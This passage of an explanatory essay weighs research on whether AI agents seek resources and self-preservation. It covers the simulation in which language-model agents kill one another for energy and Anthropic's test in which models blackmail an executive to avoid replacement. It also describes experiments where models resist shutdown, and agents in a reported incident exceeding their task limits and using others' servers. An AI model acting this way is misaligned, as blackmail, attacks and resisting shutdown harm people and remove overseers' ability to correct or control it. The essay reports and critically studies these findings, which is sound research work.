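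The agents' behavior fits less well with the prediction that machines will protect themselves. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gain information that could only help others. One agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned that its prospects might already be near zero and that sacrificing itself was therefore rational. This does not refute the theory, because an agent surrounded by others with a similar aim may lose little by stopping, but it does count against a general instinct for survival.

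The early debate was mostly about atoms and energy, but these agents were short of information, which they thought people had. Nielsen's separate niche protects people only if they have nothing the machine lacks, and an agent whose success depends on a human test will often have reason to seek something people have.

According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR had earlier studied agents that AI companies were using internally in February and March 2026, and found no sign that they were pursuing long-term power. The July attack does not contradict this, because the agents involved were trying to pass a test that would end within days. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced their motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate this whenever an agent seriously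 misbehaves.

### Killing for energy

A simulation offers a more controlled test of whether agents take from others when resources run short. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models on a grid where each agent uses energy whether it moves or stays put, and dies when it runs out. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. In the basic version, the researchers gave the agents no goal.

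When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to and their numbers grew exponentially, much as Leitl would have expected. Once they had enough, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled near the energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Bradbury's idea that a mind would lose interest in further resources fits the GPT-4.1-mini agents better, although exploring does not mean the GPT-4o agents were hoarding.

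Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to collect. Staying still uses one unit per step, so killing the other agent could extend an agent's life by about 20 steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. One agent sent the other an apology before attacking. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

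The samples are small, as every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. The prompt also suggested the behaviour. Agents were told that they could "attack and kill other agents", and the form they filled in at each step had a line for naming a victim. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results with milder wording, but they still listed attacking as an option.

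Adding one sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. With six trials per prompt, a gap that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. Masumori and Ikegami took GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, because it faded once survival was only part of a game. But the change fits role-play just as well, since the model may have played a desperate survivor under one prompt and a good-natured player under the other.

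The agents had no task, so the attacks were not a means to one. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models pick up survival habits from human writing, which is full of them. A machine with such habits might take resources it has no use for. This danger differs from instrumental convergence, in which a machine might take resources because its goal requires them, even if it has no survival habits.

### Resisting shutdown

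In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that stepping on the poison in the way would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, whether or not the path was poisoned. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. It might have done so because it put survival ahead of the task, or because it cared only about the treasure and expected to die before reaching it.

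Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the best-known test of whether models resist replacement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email agent at an invented company. The agent discovered that an executive planned to replace it later that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the agent also had instructions to serve American interests, which the company no longer wanted to put first. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 trials, GPT-4.1 in 80, and Qwen3-235B in 9. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of trials after a small addition to it.

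Anthropic had deliberately removed the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors held the same views. Models generally preferred ethical means when they had any. The percentages therefore show what models do when blackmail seems to be the only way to succeed, not how often they would try it in a real office. Anthropic knew of no such case outside its experiments.

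The comparison between versions of the story is more informative than the rates. Anthropic saw no misconduct when the agent faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, but either one alone produced some. Misconduct caused by a conflict of goals fits instrumental convergence, since the agent was trying to carry out its instructions. Misconduct caused by replacement alone is harder to explain this way, because in that version the agent had no assigned goal and its successor was a better model with the same priorities. A machine that cared only about chess would not resist a successor that played better chess. The models that resisted may have been imitating a threatened person or a fictional machine, or may have acquired some attachment to their own survival.

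Role-play would be a reassuring explanation for misbehavior if models behaved well whenever they believed a situation was real. Anthropic had Claude judge whether its situation was real or a test before acting, and Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. This result isn't conclusive, because whatever made some runs seem more real may also have affected what Claude did.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a simpler experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for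 o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction to shut down was given priority over all others.

The models may have resisted shutdown only because they were trying to finish the maths. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply, which was to request the next problem. The models also stopped resisting when the instructions said they were being shut down so that the developers could wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If self-preservation had caused the resistance, this explanation should have increased it.

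Thorstad adds that no serious harm was at stake in the experiment and that most of the resistance came from one model. He concludes that the experiment gives little reason to expect resistance from an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe. That is a fair reading of this experiment, but clearer instructions work only on a system that gives instructions more weight than its task, and the machine that Bostrom and Omohundro described does not. The experiment suggests that o3 and GPT-5 are not machines of that kind, at least when solving maths problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to it, since many of them understood the limits of their task and exceeded those limits anyway.

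### The effects of capability and training

More capable models should reach for resources less if the cause is confusion, and more if doing so is a good strategy. The evidence is mixed. The most capable models in Schlatter's experiment were the ones that kept working past the shutdown warning. But GPT-4o attacked other agents in the simulation, while the newer GPT-4.1 never did. In Anthropic's test, some of the lowest blackmail rates came from the small Claude Haiku 3.5 and the older GPT-4o. This might mean that greater ability makes blackmail more likely, or that weaker models were less able to work out that blackmail would help.

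Persistence may matter as much as ability, because an agent that gives up on an impossible task has no reason to use anyone else's servers. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI used internally and called "highly-persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, though the models' shares also depend on how many agents ran on each.

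Extending any of these trends to a superintelligence is risky because its options would be different. As Shulman argued, an AI that would probably lose a fight has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so good behaviour from today's agents is weak evidence of what they would do if nobody could stop them. Studying today's agents also cannot show whether Brown and Bradbury were right that a superintelligence would soon lose interest in ordinary matter. These agents run on limited budgets, on computers that people own, and have never had anything like the abundance Bradbury described.

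In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks, to test more directly whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks test whether a model evades shutdown, hacks, runs copies of itself, hides unwanted behaviour, pretends to be aligned or deceives in other ways. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave all 76 tasks to an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. GPT-4o judged which responses showed instrumental behaviour.

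| Point in training | Responses showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning which of two answers people or models prefer | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

The rate rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate started at 36% and ended at 22%. Training reduced the behaviour in both models, but the larger one showed more of it both before and after training.

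This is good evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues point out that the training rewarded answers to maths and programming problems that a computer could check. Gaining resources or deceiving people would not have helped the model earn those rewards.

The result is weaker evidence that the model became safer. The model only had to describe what it would do, and some tasks invited a sinister answer, such as one that asked it to include any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". None of the six categories is about gathering resources, although hacking comes close. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later training made the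 model reason for longer, it may more often have run out of space before describing a plan.

The effect of training probably depends on what it rewards. A model rewarded for solving a self-contained maths problem has little use for other people's computers, but an agent that works for days, uses tools and has to satisfy a scorer it cannot see may find many uses for them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack believed they had such uses. Alparslan and colleagues did not test that kind of training, so their result does not show whether it would reduce or reinforce the behaviour.
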